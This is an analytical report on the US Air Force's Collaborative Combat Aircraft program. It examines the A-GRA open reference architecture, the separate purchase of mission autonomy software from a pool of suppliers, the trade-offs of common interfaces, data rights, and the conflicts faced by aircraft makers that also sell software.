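*Universal Armament Interface (UAI)*, an Air Force briefing by Edwards from about 2011, explains how an aircraft communicates with different weapons. The aircraft's program contains all the messages that any compliant weapon might need. Each weapon's file selects some of those messages, sets their values and specifies their order and timing. For example, the aircraft might send message 1, wait 30 milliseconds, send message 2, wait another 20 milliseconds and then repeat message 5 thirty times a second. Other data lets the aircraft calculate the region from which it can release the weapon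 and still hit the target.

Liu and Noble estimate that integrating a weapon takes 1.5 years with the Universal Armament Interface (UAI) and 7.5 years without it.

| Work saved | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | About $19 million | 4.5 years |
| Interface documents | About $2 million | 1 year |
| Laboratory integration | About $1 million | 6 months |
| Total | About $22 million | 6 years |

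The breakdown fits how UAI works, since most of the saving comes from the code that the data file replaces. Edwards reports a real case in which the F-15 received a laser-guided version of the JDAM bomb in days, with a change only to the data.

The size of the saving is less certain. The U.S. Air Force's *Armament/Ordnance Development* (2019), a budget document, already gave the same totals of six years and $22 million as an average for each pairing of aircraft and weapon. Neither source specifies how many pairings the average covers, how much they varied, or whether the 7.5 years was measured or estimated. The figures also come from the service that promotes the standard.

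Another difficulty is the cost of making an aircraft compliant. Edwards compares laboratory test cycles of one to five days under UAI with six to twelve weeks under the old method, but assumes that both aircraft and weapon are already UAI-certified. If converting an aircraft cost $60 million (an invented figure), the Air Force would need to add three weapons, saving $22 million on each, to recover the cost. UAI might not save money on an aircraft that will only ever carry one or two types of weapon.

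Besides the software work, engineers have to establish that the aircraft can carry and release the weapon safely. Eglin Air Force Base's *Air Force SEEK EAGLE Office* describes the separate office that does this.

UAI has also been slow to spread. The Air Force has paid companies to develop it since January 2005, yet as late as April 2024 a lieutenant general issued a memo on the priority of implementing it, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Weapons News*.

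UAI is good evidence that a fixed interface can remove years of software work, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much A-GRA will save. A bomb needs a limited set of data from the aircraft, and engineers can list most of it in advance. But mission autonomy has to handle several controllers and tasks that change in flight.

WOSA applies the same idea inside the weapon, so that the Air Force can replace a seeker or a guidance program without going back to the original maker. It requires a third party to verify compliance. In *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, compares two missiles derived from the Navy's AGM-88E. The Navy decided against a modular open design for its AGM-88G because of cost and schedule, and officials could not recall whether anyone had analysed the business case. The Air Force's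 team for the Stand-in Attack Weapon at first proposed simply repackaging the Navy's missile, but the service's leaders insisted on WOSA. Air Force officials expect this to make current development slower and more expensive but later upgrades, which have yet to happen, quicker and cheaper.

### What the law requires

Congress requires the largest defence programs that entered technology or system development after 1 January 2019 to use modular open systems "to the maximum extent practicable". In January 2021 it extended the requirement to all other defence programs, so CCA is covered whatever its official category.

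Under U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, such a system must have parts that the government can add, remove or replace over its life, and someone must verify the interfaces between them. An interface can comply by following a widely supported standard. Otherwise the contractor has to deliver three things:

- a machine-readable description of the data and how values pass across the interface
- a machine-readable account of how the interface relates to existing standards
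- documentation of what each element means

The machine-readable description could establish that a "height" field holds a number of feet, but another company would need the documentation to know whether to measure from sea level or from the ground.

Before a major program enters system development, the law requires the official in charge to determine in writing that the government has arranged to obtain the "appropriate and necessary" intellectual property rights in the main interfaces. It does not require the government to own those interfaces or the software on either side of them. The Air Force owns A-GRA outright, which is more than the law requires.

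Until 2025, Congress required the military departments to favour commercial and consensus-based standards. The amended law, as given in PolicyRisk's *Requirements Relating to Availability of Major System Interfaces*, instead requires them to ensure that interfaces come with the documentation a third party needs to integrate its own components. A government-written standard such as A-GRA fits this requirement more easily than the old one, provided its documentation is good enough.

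A December 2024 amendment also gave the Secretary of Defense a year to publish the standards used for modular open systems in contracts. The Air Force released A-GRA about seven months after that deadline. The law allows exemptions for particular contracts, so the release date alone does not prove a breach.

### Two decades of uneven results

Louden's slides describe the Air Force's earlier efforts as more than 20 years of work and dozens of open standards, developed by program offices and industry groups with "minimal crosstalk". They summarize the position in October 2024 as plenty of momentum "BUT Lacking a Cohesive Implementation Plan".

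Louden's remedy was the government reference architecture, which specifies the standard programs should use at each boundary. At that time the Air Force planned one for new aircraft, AMS GRA, and another for older ones, the Government Avionics Reference Architecture. Liu and Noble's slides, less than two years later, do not mention the second and show AMS GRA going onto older aircraft such as the RC-135 reconnaissance plane. Having one architecture is simpler, but the change shows that plans for organizing the standards can also be short-lived.

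GAO's 2025 audit examined 20 weapons programs across the services. Fourteen reported using a modular open approach to at least some extent, but none of the 20 could document a formal analysis of the approach's costs and benefits. Only four had specified the minimum set of major components in their requests for proposals. Without that list, bidders cannot know which parts the government intends to replace later.

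The B-52's new radar illustrates how programs decide whether to use an open design. The program office first planned one, expecting it to make upgrades easier through 2050 and beyond. After receiving orders to use an existing radar, the office estimated that an open design would add $40 million to $60 million, and it dropped the idea based on an informal analysis. It also worried about delay, but test failures and other problems later put the program ten months behind schedule anyway. The office may have been right about the radar, but it had no estimate of later savings to compare with the added cost.

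GAO also found that work that falls outside any single program was underfunded. The Air Force's proposed budget for fiscal year 2025 would have ended all future funding for an effort to shape technical architectures across the Air Force and Space Force. A request for money to hire experts who could help individual programs also failed.

GAO still supports open systems, and Pentagon cost analysts told its auditors that open designs had saved money and added flexibility in the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft and submarine combat systems. GAO mostly objects that programs adopt the approach without planning for it or measuring the results. Without cost-benefit analyses, supporters and critics of open systems are equally short of evidence.

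CCA was not among the 20 programs. In 2023, GAO reported that programs did not consistently plan to verify their open designs before key points such as the start of production. CCA has avoided this problem, since the Air Force flew separately bought software on both prototypes four months before it ordered the aircraft into production.

The dialect problem is harder to test this early because it appears only when many programs adapt a standard to their own needs. A-GRA could also develop dialects, since it allows each program to tailor it. With two Air Force aircraft under one program office, engineers can keep the differences small. The Navy and other future users will have their own offices, budgets and deadlines, and each will have reasons to add something the others lack.

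## The Air Force's case for buying mission software separately

Most of the older standards changed how engineers connected equipment but not how the Air Force bought it. With CCA, the Air Force has also changed how it buys equipment, under an approach officials call "software sold separately".

### The reasons officials give

In a conventional fighter program, vendor lock sets in once the Air Force has picked a winner, because the losing companies move their engineers to other work. U.S. Air Force slides on CCA list the remedy, "maintain window of competition", as the first advantage of open architectures. In February 2026, as flight tests of the separately bought software began, Colonel Helfrich said in a U.S. Air Force announcement that verifying A-GRA with several companies "proves that we are not locked into a single solution or a single vendor".

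Under the contracts of June 2026, the Air Force will order later lots of Increment 1 aircraft only from General Atomics and Anduril, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*. Those two can still compete for a bigger share of the orders. For mission autonomy, by contrast, six companies stay eligible for six years. The difference makes practical sense because competition costs less to maintain in software. A company that wanted to offer a third aircraft in 2029 would need a factory, a supply chain and its own flight-test program, while a company with rival software could do much of its work in simulation and borrow an aircraft for the rest.

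Officials also argue that software improves faster than airframes, and that buying both under a single contract would slow software to the airframe's pace. In its slides, the Air Force counts the CCA aircraft's move from preliminary design to production in under three years as an achievement. Ben Bradley of Shield AI, a retired Air Force pilot, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that putting his company's software on a new aircraft takes weeks. Helfrich plans to start with a "minimum viable product", the simplest version worth giving to users, and improve it with operators' help.

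The program's setbacks only partly support this argument. Anduril missed its target of flying the YFQ-44A by the summer of 2025 because its software was not ready, and the aircraft first flew in late October. The General Atomics aircraft crashed in April 2026 because its autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In both cases the aircraft's maker had written the software at fault, so buying mission software separately would not have prevented either problem. At best, separate buying let the mission software teams keep working in simulation while the makers fixed their own code.

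General White, who oversees the program, emphasises a different benefit, that a company that loses can come back. "If you're eliminated from a competition, the door never remains closed," he said at a symposium in February 2026. The company can keep developing its product in the meantime, though perhaps without government money. This matters because the Air Force cannot be sure of picking the right software at the start. The products are still immature, and the supplier with the best software in 2027 may have fallen behind by 2030. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink says that a competition among several companies "keeps the door open for the breakthroughs necessary to maintain air superiority".

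The last reason is reuse. According to the slides, the architecture will "prevent double spending", because software written for one aircraft can be used on the next. Nine companies are working on concepts for Increment 2, the second batch of CCA, and the Air Force expects up to six designs to emerge from that stage in 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force plans downselect for second CCA batch next year* (2026). Other services may also become customers. The Air Force has agreed with the Navy, the Marine Corps and US Special Operations Command on a common baseline that includes autonomy, the reference architecture and the data link, Helfrich says in Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026). The software contracts require that baseline.

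### The arithmetic of a common interface

Without a common interface, engineers would have to build a custom adapter for each pairing of mission autonomy product and aircraft. If there are *a* aircraft and *s* software suppliers with one product each, the Air Force would need *a* × *s* adapters to be able to put any product on any aircraft. With a common interface, engineers would have to make each aircraft and each product conform to the standard once, for a total of *a* + *s* pieces of work.

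| Aircraft | Software suppliers | Adapters without a common interface | Conformances with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 11 |

The first row is roughly the program as the Air Force described it in February 2026, with two prototypes and two named suppliers. At that size, the standard saved no integration work. The second row includes the three suppliers that now have funding, and the third includes the whole pool. The fourth adds three aircraft, which might come from Increment 2 or another service.

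The gap widens because the number of adapters is the number of suppliers multiplied by the number of aircraft. With six suppliers, each new aircraft requires six more adapters, whereas under a shared architecture only the new aircraft has to be made to conform. A new software supplier benefits in the same way. Without the architecture, it would have to build five adapters to compete on five aircraft, each with help from a different aircraft maker, and some of those makers sell rival software.

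These counts weight an adapter and a conformance equally, though the two probably take different amounts of work. A standard has to cover messages that a particular pair of products may never exchange, so conforming to it could easily cost more than writing one adapter. With two aircraft and six suppliers, the standard saves money only if a conformance costs less than 1.5 times as much as an adapter (12 ÷ 8). With five aircraft, that limit rises to about 2.7.

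Even with the standard, the aircraft's maker still has to integrate and test each supplier's software. Suppose, for illustration, that this takes a quarter of the effort of building a full adapter, and that making one aircraft or one supplier's software conform to the standard takes as much effort as an adapter. Two aircraft and six suppliers then require 8 + 3 = 11 units of work, against 12 without the standard, so the integration work cuts the saving from four units to one. With five aircraft, the saving is still large, at 11 + 7.5 = 18.5 units against 30. The financial case for A-GRA therefore depends heavily on aircraft that the Air Force has not yet chosen.

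The case also depends on the Air Force wanting more than one supplier. If only one supplier's software were ever going to fly on the two Increment 1 aircraft, two adapters would be enough, whereas the standard would require the software and both aircraft to conform. A common interface saves money when the Air Force keeps many suppliers in contention.

### From five secret suppliers to a pool of six

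In July 2024 Brigadier General Jason Voorheis, who then ran the office that buys fighters, told reporters that five companies held contracts to develop mission autonomy software for Increment 1. Montalbano (2024), in *Air Force selects five vendors to build CCA autonomy*, reported that they were a mix of traditional and non-traditional businesses and that Voorheis would not name them because of the program's classification. By then, the two aircraft makers had been competing publicly for three months.

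In September 2025 Aviation Week reported that the Air Force had chosen Shield AI and RTX, the parent of Collins, to supply the software. Two sources confirmed this to Breaking Defense (*RTX, Shield AI picked to give Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomous capabilities*, 2025). RTX's software would go on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44A. One source added that Anduril had competed for the software contract, separately from its aircraft, and lost. An Air Force spokesperson declined to comment.

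The Air Force confirmed the two suppliers on 12 February 2026. On 25 February, Helfrich said that a YFQ-44A had flown under Shield AI's software and then switched to a second product without landing. The second product was Anduril's Lattice. In a blog post, Jason Levin, Anduril's senior vice president for engineering, hinted that the company had paid for the work itself.

At that time Helfrich expected to choose both the aircraft and the mission software by the end of the year, FlightGlobal reported. The aircraft decision came early, on 17 June. The software contest among the pool of six went on longer, with funding for Anduril, Collins and Shield AI. The choice of a primary supplier moved to the summer of 2027.

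Anduril's recovery is the best evidence that a losing supplier can return. The report that it lost comes from one anonymous source, and the Air Force has never confirmed that Anduril was among the original five. But even if the source is wrong, a company outside the officially announced pair got into the final three. The February announcement named only Collins and Shield AI as the program's mission autonomy vendors, and four months later Anduril was funded alongside them.

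However, Anduril was unusually well placed to do this. It builds the YFQ-44A, so it already had a suitable jet, engineers who knew the jet's flight autonomy, and a test program under way. A software company without an aircraft would have needed someone to lend it one.

Northrop Grumman had less success with its aircraft. It lost the first round in 2024 and built a new design with its own money. In December 2025 the Air Force designated that aircraft the YFQ-48A. But when the competition reopened, Northrop Grumman won no production contract, according to Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (2026). White's open door lets a company compete again at its own expense, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

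### Sidekick, Hivemind and Lattice

The three funded suppliers have revealed more about where their software has flown and how they sell it than about how it makes decisions.

A Collins spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Sidekick flew on "three or four" types of aircraft during its classified development. The company says Sidekick is the result of nearly a decade of investment. Collins is an established supplier of aircraft electronics and, unlike its two rivals, is not promoting an uncrewed fighter of its own, so it has little reason to favour one airframe over another.

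Shield AI presents Hivemind as a pilot that can learn to fly almost anything, and has put it on jets, target drones and a helicopter. Other companies use it to develop autonomy for their own aircraft. In October 2026, Shield AI said Hivemind had helped Honeywell Aerospace achieve autonomous flight in six weeks instead of 54 (Terrill, 2026, *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*). The figure comes from the seller, and getting an aircraft to fly itself is much easier than getting it to fight. Shield AI is also designing an aircraft, the X-BAT, which is about the size of an F-16 and takes off vertically under Hivemind's control. If the X-BAT enters a later CCA competition, Shield AI will be selling both the aircraft and the software, as Anduril does now.

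Anduril uses the Lattice name for both its CCA mission autonomy and the software that connects many of its drones and sensors. Its approach is the most integrated of the three because it writes the mission autonomy, the flight autonomy beneath it and much of the surrounding network. That could help Anduril find and fix faults quickly. If Lattice wins, the Air Force will rely on A-GRA and the rest of the pool to be able to replace it on Anduril's own aircraft.

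### What the contract rewards

The June 2026 award has two parts. The first is a six-year baseline contract that makes all six companies eligible for orders without guaranteeing them any work. The second is a set of options that fund the three front runners through the first of two six-month phases. The Air Force chose these three for their ability to meet what it calls "aggressive schedule and affordability requirements".

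The competition has two short phases, both aimed at initial operational capability, the point at which a unit can first use the system for its intended missions. After the first six months, the Air Force will assess each product's progress and keep one or two companies for the second phase. The winner must reach the target by the summer of 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A company that starts slowly risks being eliminated after six months, and each has good reason to work first on whatever the capability criteria measure. This pressure suits the Air Force, which wrote in its slides on the program that "schedule is sacred".

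This approach suits some kinds of work less well. Suppose a supplier has to choose between finishing a required patrol skill and rebuilding its planner to cope better with faulty sensor data. The patrol skill will count at the next assessment. The new planner might take a year and make the product look worse in the meantime, so the supplier will probably put it off, even if it would matter more in a war. How much this distorts suppliers' choices depends on the assessment criteria, which the Air Force has not made public.

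The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software provides combat capability that matches operators' needs and feedback. It calls this a "first-of-its-kind award fee exposure strategy". Under most software contracts, a company earns its money by delivering what the specification lists, even if users dislike the product.

The announcement does not give the price of a licence or the share of it at risk, both of which determine how strong the incentive is. Suppose that a licence costs $500,000 per aircraft and that a fifth of it depends on the operators' verdict. A supplier with its software on 150 aircraft would have $15 million at stake, and on 500 aircraft $50 million. The supplier would then have good reason to spend several million dollars fixing a widespread complaint. If only a fiftieth of the fee were at risk, it would have $1.5 million at stake on 150 aircraft and might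 prefer to accept the penalty.

The fee can also reward qualities that a message test cannot measure. Lieutenant Colonel Jensen wants to be able to ask the autonomy after a flight why it acted as it did. A-GRA compliance doesn't require a good answer, but a company whose fee depends on Jensen's unit has a reason to provide one. However, pilots may favor software that flies predictably and as they would, and mark down an unfamiliar tactic that works. The Air Force says combat performance will count along with pilot feedback, which should limit this problem if it can measure performance well.

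Blame will be harder to assign. If a CCA arrives late at its patrol, the mission autonomy may have planned badly, the flight autonomy may have rejected a good route, or a poor radio link may have delayed the pilot's order. A supplier will contest a lower fee for somebody else's mistake. A-GRA should help, because the recorded messages would show which instructions each party sent and which it refused.

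At any time in the six years, the Air Force can buy licences from any of the six companies. Even if it never does, that option limits what the primary supplier can charge, and the limit depends on the cost of switching. Suppose that retesting a rival's software and retraining the pilots would cost $60 million. With 150 aircraft, the primary supplier could charge up to $400,000 more per aircraft than its rival before a switch paid for itself. With 500 aircraft and the same switching cost, it could charge only $120,000 more. The larger fleet now planned would therefore strengthen the Air Force's bargaining position, as long as most of the switching cost is a one-time expense and doesn't recur with each aircraft.

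When the Air Force switches software, A-GRA reduces only the cost of connecting the new product to the aircraft. Pilots who have spent two years learning how one product behaves will still have to learn another.

Every company in the pool must keep complying with A-GRA throughout the contract. If the requirement applied only at the start, a supplier could pass the tests, win the contract and then agree with an aircraft's maker to use private messages that worked better than the standard ones. Within a few years, no other product could replace the supplier's software. Anduril would have the best opportunity to do this because it makes both an aircraft and mission software. The rule makes using private messages in this way a breach of contract, but the government has to test regularly to detect it.

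Compliance costs money each time the standard changes. Funded suppliers can do the work as part of their development, but the other three have to pay for it themselves or let their products fall out of date.

Helfrich told DefenseScoop that the Air Force plans a large fly-off "at the three-year point" to compare the pool's products and decide whether to stay with the initial winner. Three years from the June 2026 award would be mid-2029, about two years after the choice of a primary supplier. The winner would therefore have to compete again with the suppliers it beat.

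The main uncertainty in the Air Force's plan is whether the losing companies will keep developing their software. A company that loses in 2027 would have to pay its engineers for two years without revenue from Increment 1 licences, while the primary supplier learns from operators' daily use. It would still have some reasons to continue, because the Air Force is running a separate competition for command-and-control software that is open to the whole pool, Increment 2 will need mission autonomy, and the agreement with the other services could create more customers. If those opportunities bring in little business, the Air Force may have six eligible companies in 2029 but only one or two up-to-date products. Critics of buying the software separately have other objections, mostly about who is responsible for the aircraft as a whole.

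Although any company can now build to A-GRA, the announced licensing terms cover only the six members of the pool. A start-up that wrote new software in 2028 might have to sell it through one of them, perhaps as a skill, or wait for another contract. The baseline contract expires in mid-2032, about when the Air Force hopes to have its 500 aircraft. The service will need new terms for the software those aircraft use in the years afterwards.

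### The competition in December 2026

The first six-month phase ends in mid-December 2026 if it began with the 17 June announcement. As of 5 December, the Air Force had not announced a further selection, so Anduril, Collins and Shield AI all remained in the funded competition.

Both aircraft are due to take part in Emerald Flag, a test exercise, during the same month. The exercise is meant to continue validating CCA and integrating them into the Air Force's inventory, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). A spokesperson said the service would release limited details afterwards and would not discuss test plans or desired outcomes in advance, so it is not publicly known whether the exercise will count towards the software assessment.

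Helfrich has left open whether one company or two will advance to the second phase. If two advance, the Air Force would have until the summer of 2027 a funded rival that is ready to take over. If only one does, that company would in effect become the primary supplier half a year early. To keep the price down, the Air Force would then have to rely on companies it is no longer paying.

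## The case for buying aircraft and software together

If one company supplied both the aircraft and its mission software, it could tune each to suit the other, and the Air Force would know whom to hold responsible when a mission failed. Companies in the CCA program have little reason to make this case in public, because all six software suppliers want Air Force licences and both aircraft makers are among the six. Parts of the case come from a drone maker outside the program, industry groups and government auditors. Other parts have no well-known advocate, so readers can judge them only on their reasoning.

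### Performance lost at the interface

Skydio, which makes small drones, still sells its aircraft and autonomy software as a package. A Skydio spokesperson says in Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Autonomy Stack* that the company designs the whole system, so that "perception, planning and control are optimized together".

The earlier patrol example shows how an interface can reduce an aircraft's performance. After the flight autonomy rejected a turn with a radius of 1 nautical mile, the mission autonomy used 1.5 miles instead. Solving the same equation for the airframe's load limit of 3 gives a radius of about 1.04 miles, so software with direct access to the limit could have chosen 1.05 miles at first. At 450 knots, reversing course takes about 38 seconds with the wider turn and 26 with the tighter one. An oval has two such turns, so the aircraft spends about 23 more seconds turning on each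 lap. That delay matters little on a patrol, but it could be fatal for an aircraft evading a missile.

A better message would recover most of the loss. The flight autonomy could report the tightest turn available, updating it as speed, altitude and fuel change. But a standard includes only the quantities its drafters thought to include, and a manufacturer may prefer to publish a cautious limit.

The Air Force accepts part of this argument. Colonel Helfrich told Air & Space Forces Magazine that flight autonomy consists of the parts "highly coupled" with safety-critical software, and the Air Force buys those parts with the aircraft. The disagreement is therefore over which other software, if any, it should buy with the aircraft. Skydio's approach makes most sense for a small drone flying among obstacles, which may have to change its flight path in a fraction of a second in response to a camera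 image. A CCA that fires missiles from beyond visual range usually has longer to decide. The case for integration would be stronger if the Air Force wanted CCA to dogfight at close range.

Some critics would still buy aircraft and software separately but loosen the government's standards. GAO itself cautioned in its 2025 audit that managing hundreds or thousands of open interfaces in one system can be costly and impractical. It advised programs to open the interfaces around parts that are likely to change or fail, or that have to work with other systems, and mission autonomy clearly meets those criteria.

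Changes to the standards are a bigger problem. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the programs for a new Army engine and an Air Force cruise missile both said their greatest difficulty with open systems was that new policies, guidance and standards arrived when engineers were already verifying the design. CCA suppliers face the same risk with every revision of A-GRA, because their contracts require continuous compliance. The Air Force could freeze each version for a year or two, but suppliers would then have to wait for any new message they needed.

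### Who answers for a failed mission

Suppose a CCA runs out of fuel on the way home. The flight autonomy correctly reported how much fuel was left. The mission autonomy calculated from the aircraft maker's consumption figures that this would last 60 minutes, and allowed 55 minutes for the return. But those figures were for an aircraft without missiles under its wings. This aircraft was carrying missiles, and their drag raised consumption by a fifth, so the fuel lasted only 50 minutes.

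The aircraft and the software could both have passed every compliance test. The aircraft maker can argue that the software supplier should have allowed for the drag, and the supplier can argue that the maker should have reported it. Both can add that the government's standard required neither. With a single supplier, the Air Force would have one company to hold responsible, and that company would employ both the aircraft and the software engineers.

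The Air Force has partly dealt with this by making the aircraft's maker responsible for integration. However, the maker cannot fully control the combined system, since it may have no right to inspect or repair another company's code. After an accident, investigators could tell from recorded messages that no drag figure was sent across the interface, but not who should have sent one, so the contracts need to assign that duty in advance.

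The April 2026 crash of a YFQ-42A was a simpler case because the error was in General Atomics' own autopilot. The company resumed flying after about six weeks. Two companies that shared a fault would probably have taken longer, if only because they would have had to agree on whose code to change. The crash also shows that having one responsible company doesn't prevent mistakes at the boundary between an aircraft's software and its physical behaviour.

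Knowing who is responsible for a fault is also less useful if the Air Force cannot act on it. If it depended on one company for the aircraft, the software and every later update, the Air Force could identify who was at fault immediately but would have no practical way to replace that company.

### Testing every pairing

A common interface saves engineers from writing custom adapters, but they still have to test each software product on each aircraft. The two Increment 1 designs differ in handling and in how they carry weapons, so a tactic that works on one may need different timing on the other.

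The program has already lacked the time to flight-test every pairing of aircraft and software. Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that his company has to be able to fly both aircraft in simulation. For flight tests, the Air Force paired the company with only one because there was not enough time to do more. In February 2026, a YFQ-44A flew test points under Hivemind, switched software in mid-air, and repeated them under Lattice, according to an Anduril press release published by Joint Forces News (2026). The standard made the switch possible, but it did not remove the need to test the aircraft with the second software package.

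Each update requires new testing on every pairing of software and aircraft it affects. Suppose three suppliers each release four new versions of their software a year, and two aircraft makers each revise their flight autonomy twice a year. Each of the six pairings then needs six rounds of testing a year, for a total of 36. If each maker supplied all the software for its own aircraft, it could release both kinds of update together. Each aircraft would then need only four rounds a year, for a total of eight.

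This comparison is least favorable to buying separately while the competition lasts. Once the Air Force has a primary supplier, one product on two aircraft needs 12 rounds. Any further testing is for keeping rival products ready as backups, and the Air Force can reduce it by testing them less often. Simulation can also replace many of the rounds if it represents each aircraft accurately.

Shield AI (2026) defends open standards partly on the grounds of speed, saying that hardware upgrades take years while software upgrades on a standard architecture can take weeks. This is a good reason to put new capability into software, but it does little to support buying the software separately, because an integrated supplier can also update its own software in weeks.

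### Engineers to run the standard

In an integrated product, the supplier's engineers maintain the internal interfaces. With A-GRA, the government has to revise the standard, maintain the reference implementation and test harness, settle disputes over what the standard means, and check that six suppliers still comply. A-GRA's interfaces are also now public, which adds security work. Program officials told GAO that publicly available interfaces may help adversaries find weaknesses to exploit.

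The Defense Department has been losing people who could do this. Of the 48 programs that GAO asked about their workforce for its 2026 assessment, 40 reported problems and 37 reported staff cuts. Most of those that lost staff could not replace them all. One program lost 38% of its core personnel in a year and replaced a third of them, which left its core staff about a quarter smaller. Another program estimated that an outside recruit needs eight months to a year to get through hiring and security clearance and learn enough to contribute.

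GAO did not assess CCA individually, so Helfrich's office may be better staffed. But an earlier GAO audit, reported by Inside Defense, had already found that the Pentagon did not know whether its program offices had the systems engineering skills that open systems require. In the 2025 audit, officials in the offices that approve acquisition plans admitted that they had limited capacity to review those plans' sections on open systems. A year later, the Pentagon had not acted on 11 of that audit's 14 recommendations.

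Supporters of A-GRA can reply that one architecture group serves many programs, which is cheaper than having each program maintain its own standard. Buying everything from one company would still require government engineers to judge whether its prices and explanations for problems are reasonable, though probably fewer of them.

If the government's group falls behind, suppliers will settle unclear points among themselves rather than wait, and the company with the most engineers and an aircraft to test on will have the most influence. The Air Force would still own the document, but an aircraft maker could decide what it means in practice.

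### What the government owns and what it licenses

An open interface leaves many things private, and some of them matter more than the interface when the Air Force wants to change or replace a product.

| Item | What it is | Position in the CCA program |
|---|---|---|
| A-GRA | The messages and the rules for exchanging them | The government owns it |
| Mission autonomy | The finished software that runs on the aircraft | The Air Force licenses it |
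| Source code | The readable program that engineers edit | No terms announced |
| Trained weights | The numbers that a neural network learns and that determine its behaviour | No terms announced |
| Training and simulation data | Scenarios, flight recordings, and models of aircraft and enemies | No terms announced |

The U.S. Air Force announced the first two arrangements with the June 2026 contracts. The announcement does not mention the other three items, but the licences are not public, so the Air Force may have negotiated access to some or all of those items.

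Suppose an enemy fields a longer-range missile and CCA begin turning away from it too late. If the Air Force has only the finished software, it has to ask the supplier for a change. If it also has the source code and the right to modify it, its own engineers could find a rule such as "turn away at 40 miles" and raise the number.

If a neural network makes the decision, the source code may contain no such rule. The behaviour is spread across millions of weights, which nobody can safely edit by hand. With the weights and the training software, engineers could train the network further on simulated encounters with the new missile. They would also need the original scenarios to check that the network had not become worse at other tasks, such as holding formation. Without those, they might have to build and train a replacement from scratch.

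US defence contracts have long tied the government's rights in software to who paid for its development. When a company has paid for all of it, the government can usually use the software but cannot give it to a competitor. Anduril says it invested its own funds in Lattice for CCA, and Collins cites years of investment in Sidekick. The government therefore probably has weak rights to the older parts of these products and stronger rights to work done under the new contracts.

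Having a right to data does not guarantee receiving it. GAO examined five weapon systems already in service, including the F-35, whose maker, Lockheed Martin, also supplies its central software. It found that officials and contractors may read the same laws and contract terms differently, which leads to disputes over what data the contractor must deliver and makes the systems harder to sustain. The Pentagon has no comprehensive strategy for such problems, according to Defense Daily's account of GAO's work. Buying the F-35 and its software together did not secure the data, and buying CCA aircraft and software separately will not do so either unless the contracts specify what data must be delivered.

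Companies have reasons to resist strict data-rights terms. GAO reported that when the Defense Department consulted on new rules for open systems, industry representatives objected that the department wanted programs to acquire more data rights than the programs needed. The department began writing those rules in 2012 and had not finished them as of January 2025. A company that expects to surrender its source code and model weights will charge more or keep its best work out of the product. A start-up whose software is its only asset might not bid. Strict terms could therefore reduce the competition the Air Force is trying to create.

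Training environments are even harder to share. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions* describes Anduril flying four jet-powered "clay pigeon" drones at its own test site in Texas. The drones formed a defensive patrol, and a test operator then inserted a simulated Chinese J-35 fighter. Anduril has also built faster-than-real-time simulations and automated tests. Lattice could comply with A-GRA in every message even if much of what makes it good, including these training environments, remained with Anduril.

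The Air Force has a partial remedy. Because its own pilots and operators will fly the aircraft, it could record every message that crosses the interface and give the recordings to all six suppliers. The recordings would include the aircraft's position, its sensor reports, the pilot's orders and the requests that the flight autonomy rejected. A rival could use them to build realistic test scenarios, although they would not reveal how the mission autonomy reached its decisions.

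Lock-in could also grow as a supplier's software spreads to more aircraft. Ryan Bunge of Collins told Inside Unmanned Systems that A-GRA lets a company invest in a single autonomy core and use it on many aircraft. If one core spread across Increment 1, Increment 2 and the Navy's aircraft, the Air Force would not depend on any one airframe maker but might depend on one software company for the whole fleet. Buying aircraft and software together would not solve this, since the supplier would hold the same private data and the aircraft design as well. The risk is a reason to seek tougher licence terms.

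### Companies on both sides of the interface

Anduril has to integrate its rivals' software into the FQ-44A while competing to put its own software, Lattice, on both Increment 1 aircraft. General Atomics could face the same conflict if it won funding for its own software.

A company that hosts a rival's software gains useful information. Anduril's aircraft engineers can see how Hivemind behaves in flight and where it performs poorly. They also know about changes to the flight autonomy before anyone else. If the Lattice team heard of a change three months ahead and Shield AI received formal notice two weeks ahead, Lattice would be ready sooner without anyone having broken the standard.

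Anduril lost the software competition in mid-2025, as the company has since confirmed. Having its own jet also helped it recover, because it could fly Lattice on it while the Air Force was not considering the software for Increment 1.

The conflict is sharper on the FQ-42A. If Lattice wins, General Atomics will have to give Anduril, its main competitor, enough technical detail to make the software work well on that aircraft. Helfrich told Air & Space Forces Magazine that each maker's share of aircraft orders will depend partly on how well it delivers "capability at speed and scale". A late or poor version of Lattice for the FQ-42A could push orders towards Anduril. If an aircraft cost $25 million and a software licence $500,000 (both invented figures), one aircraft order that moved to Anduril would bring in as much revenue as 50 licences.

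Nothing public suggests that Anduril has neglected or would neglect a rival's aircraft. It has strong reasons not to, since part of its licence fee would depend on operators' opinions and the Air Force is too important a customer to lose. Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* is optimistic, arguing that the Pentagon now expects competitors to work well together. But the Air Force would struggle to tell deliberate neglect from an ordinary delay.

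Anduril's public account of its separate aircraft and software teams omits who can see a rival's test data and which managers oversee both teams, and how well the separation works depends on those details. The Air Force could add its own protections, though all of them would require government engineers. It could notify every supplier on the same day about changes to flight autonomy, decide for itself how much flight time each product gets, and compare products in a simulation that no supplier controls.

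Buying aircraft and software together would remove the conflict, because no aircraft maker would have to host a competitor's software. The Air Force could also bar companies that build uncrewed fighters from supplying mission autonomy. That would exclude Anduril and General Atomics, and probably Shield AI, which is developing the X-BAT. A strict rule would also exclude Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which both bid to build Increment 1 aircraft, and leave Collins as the only supplier.

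## Does the same software fly different aircraft? The flight tests

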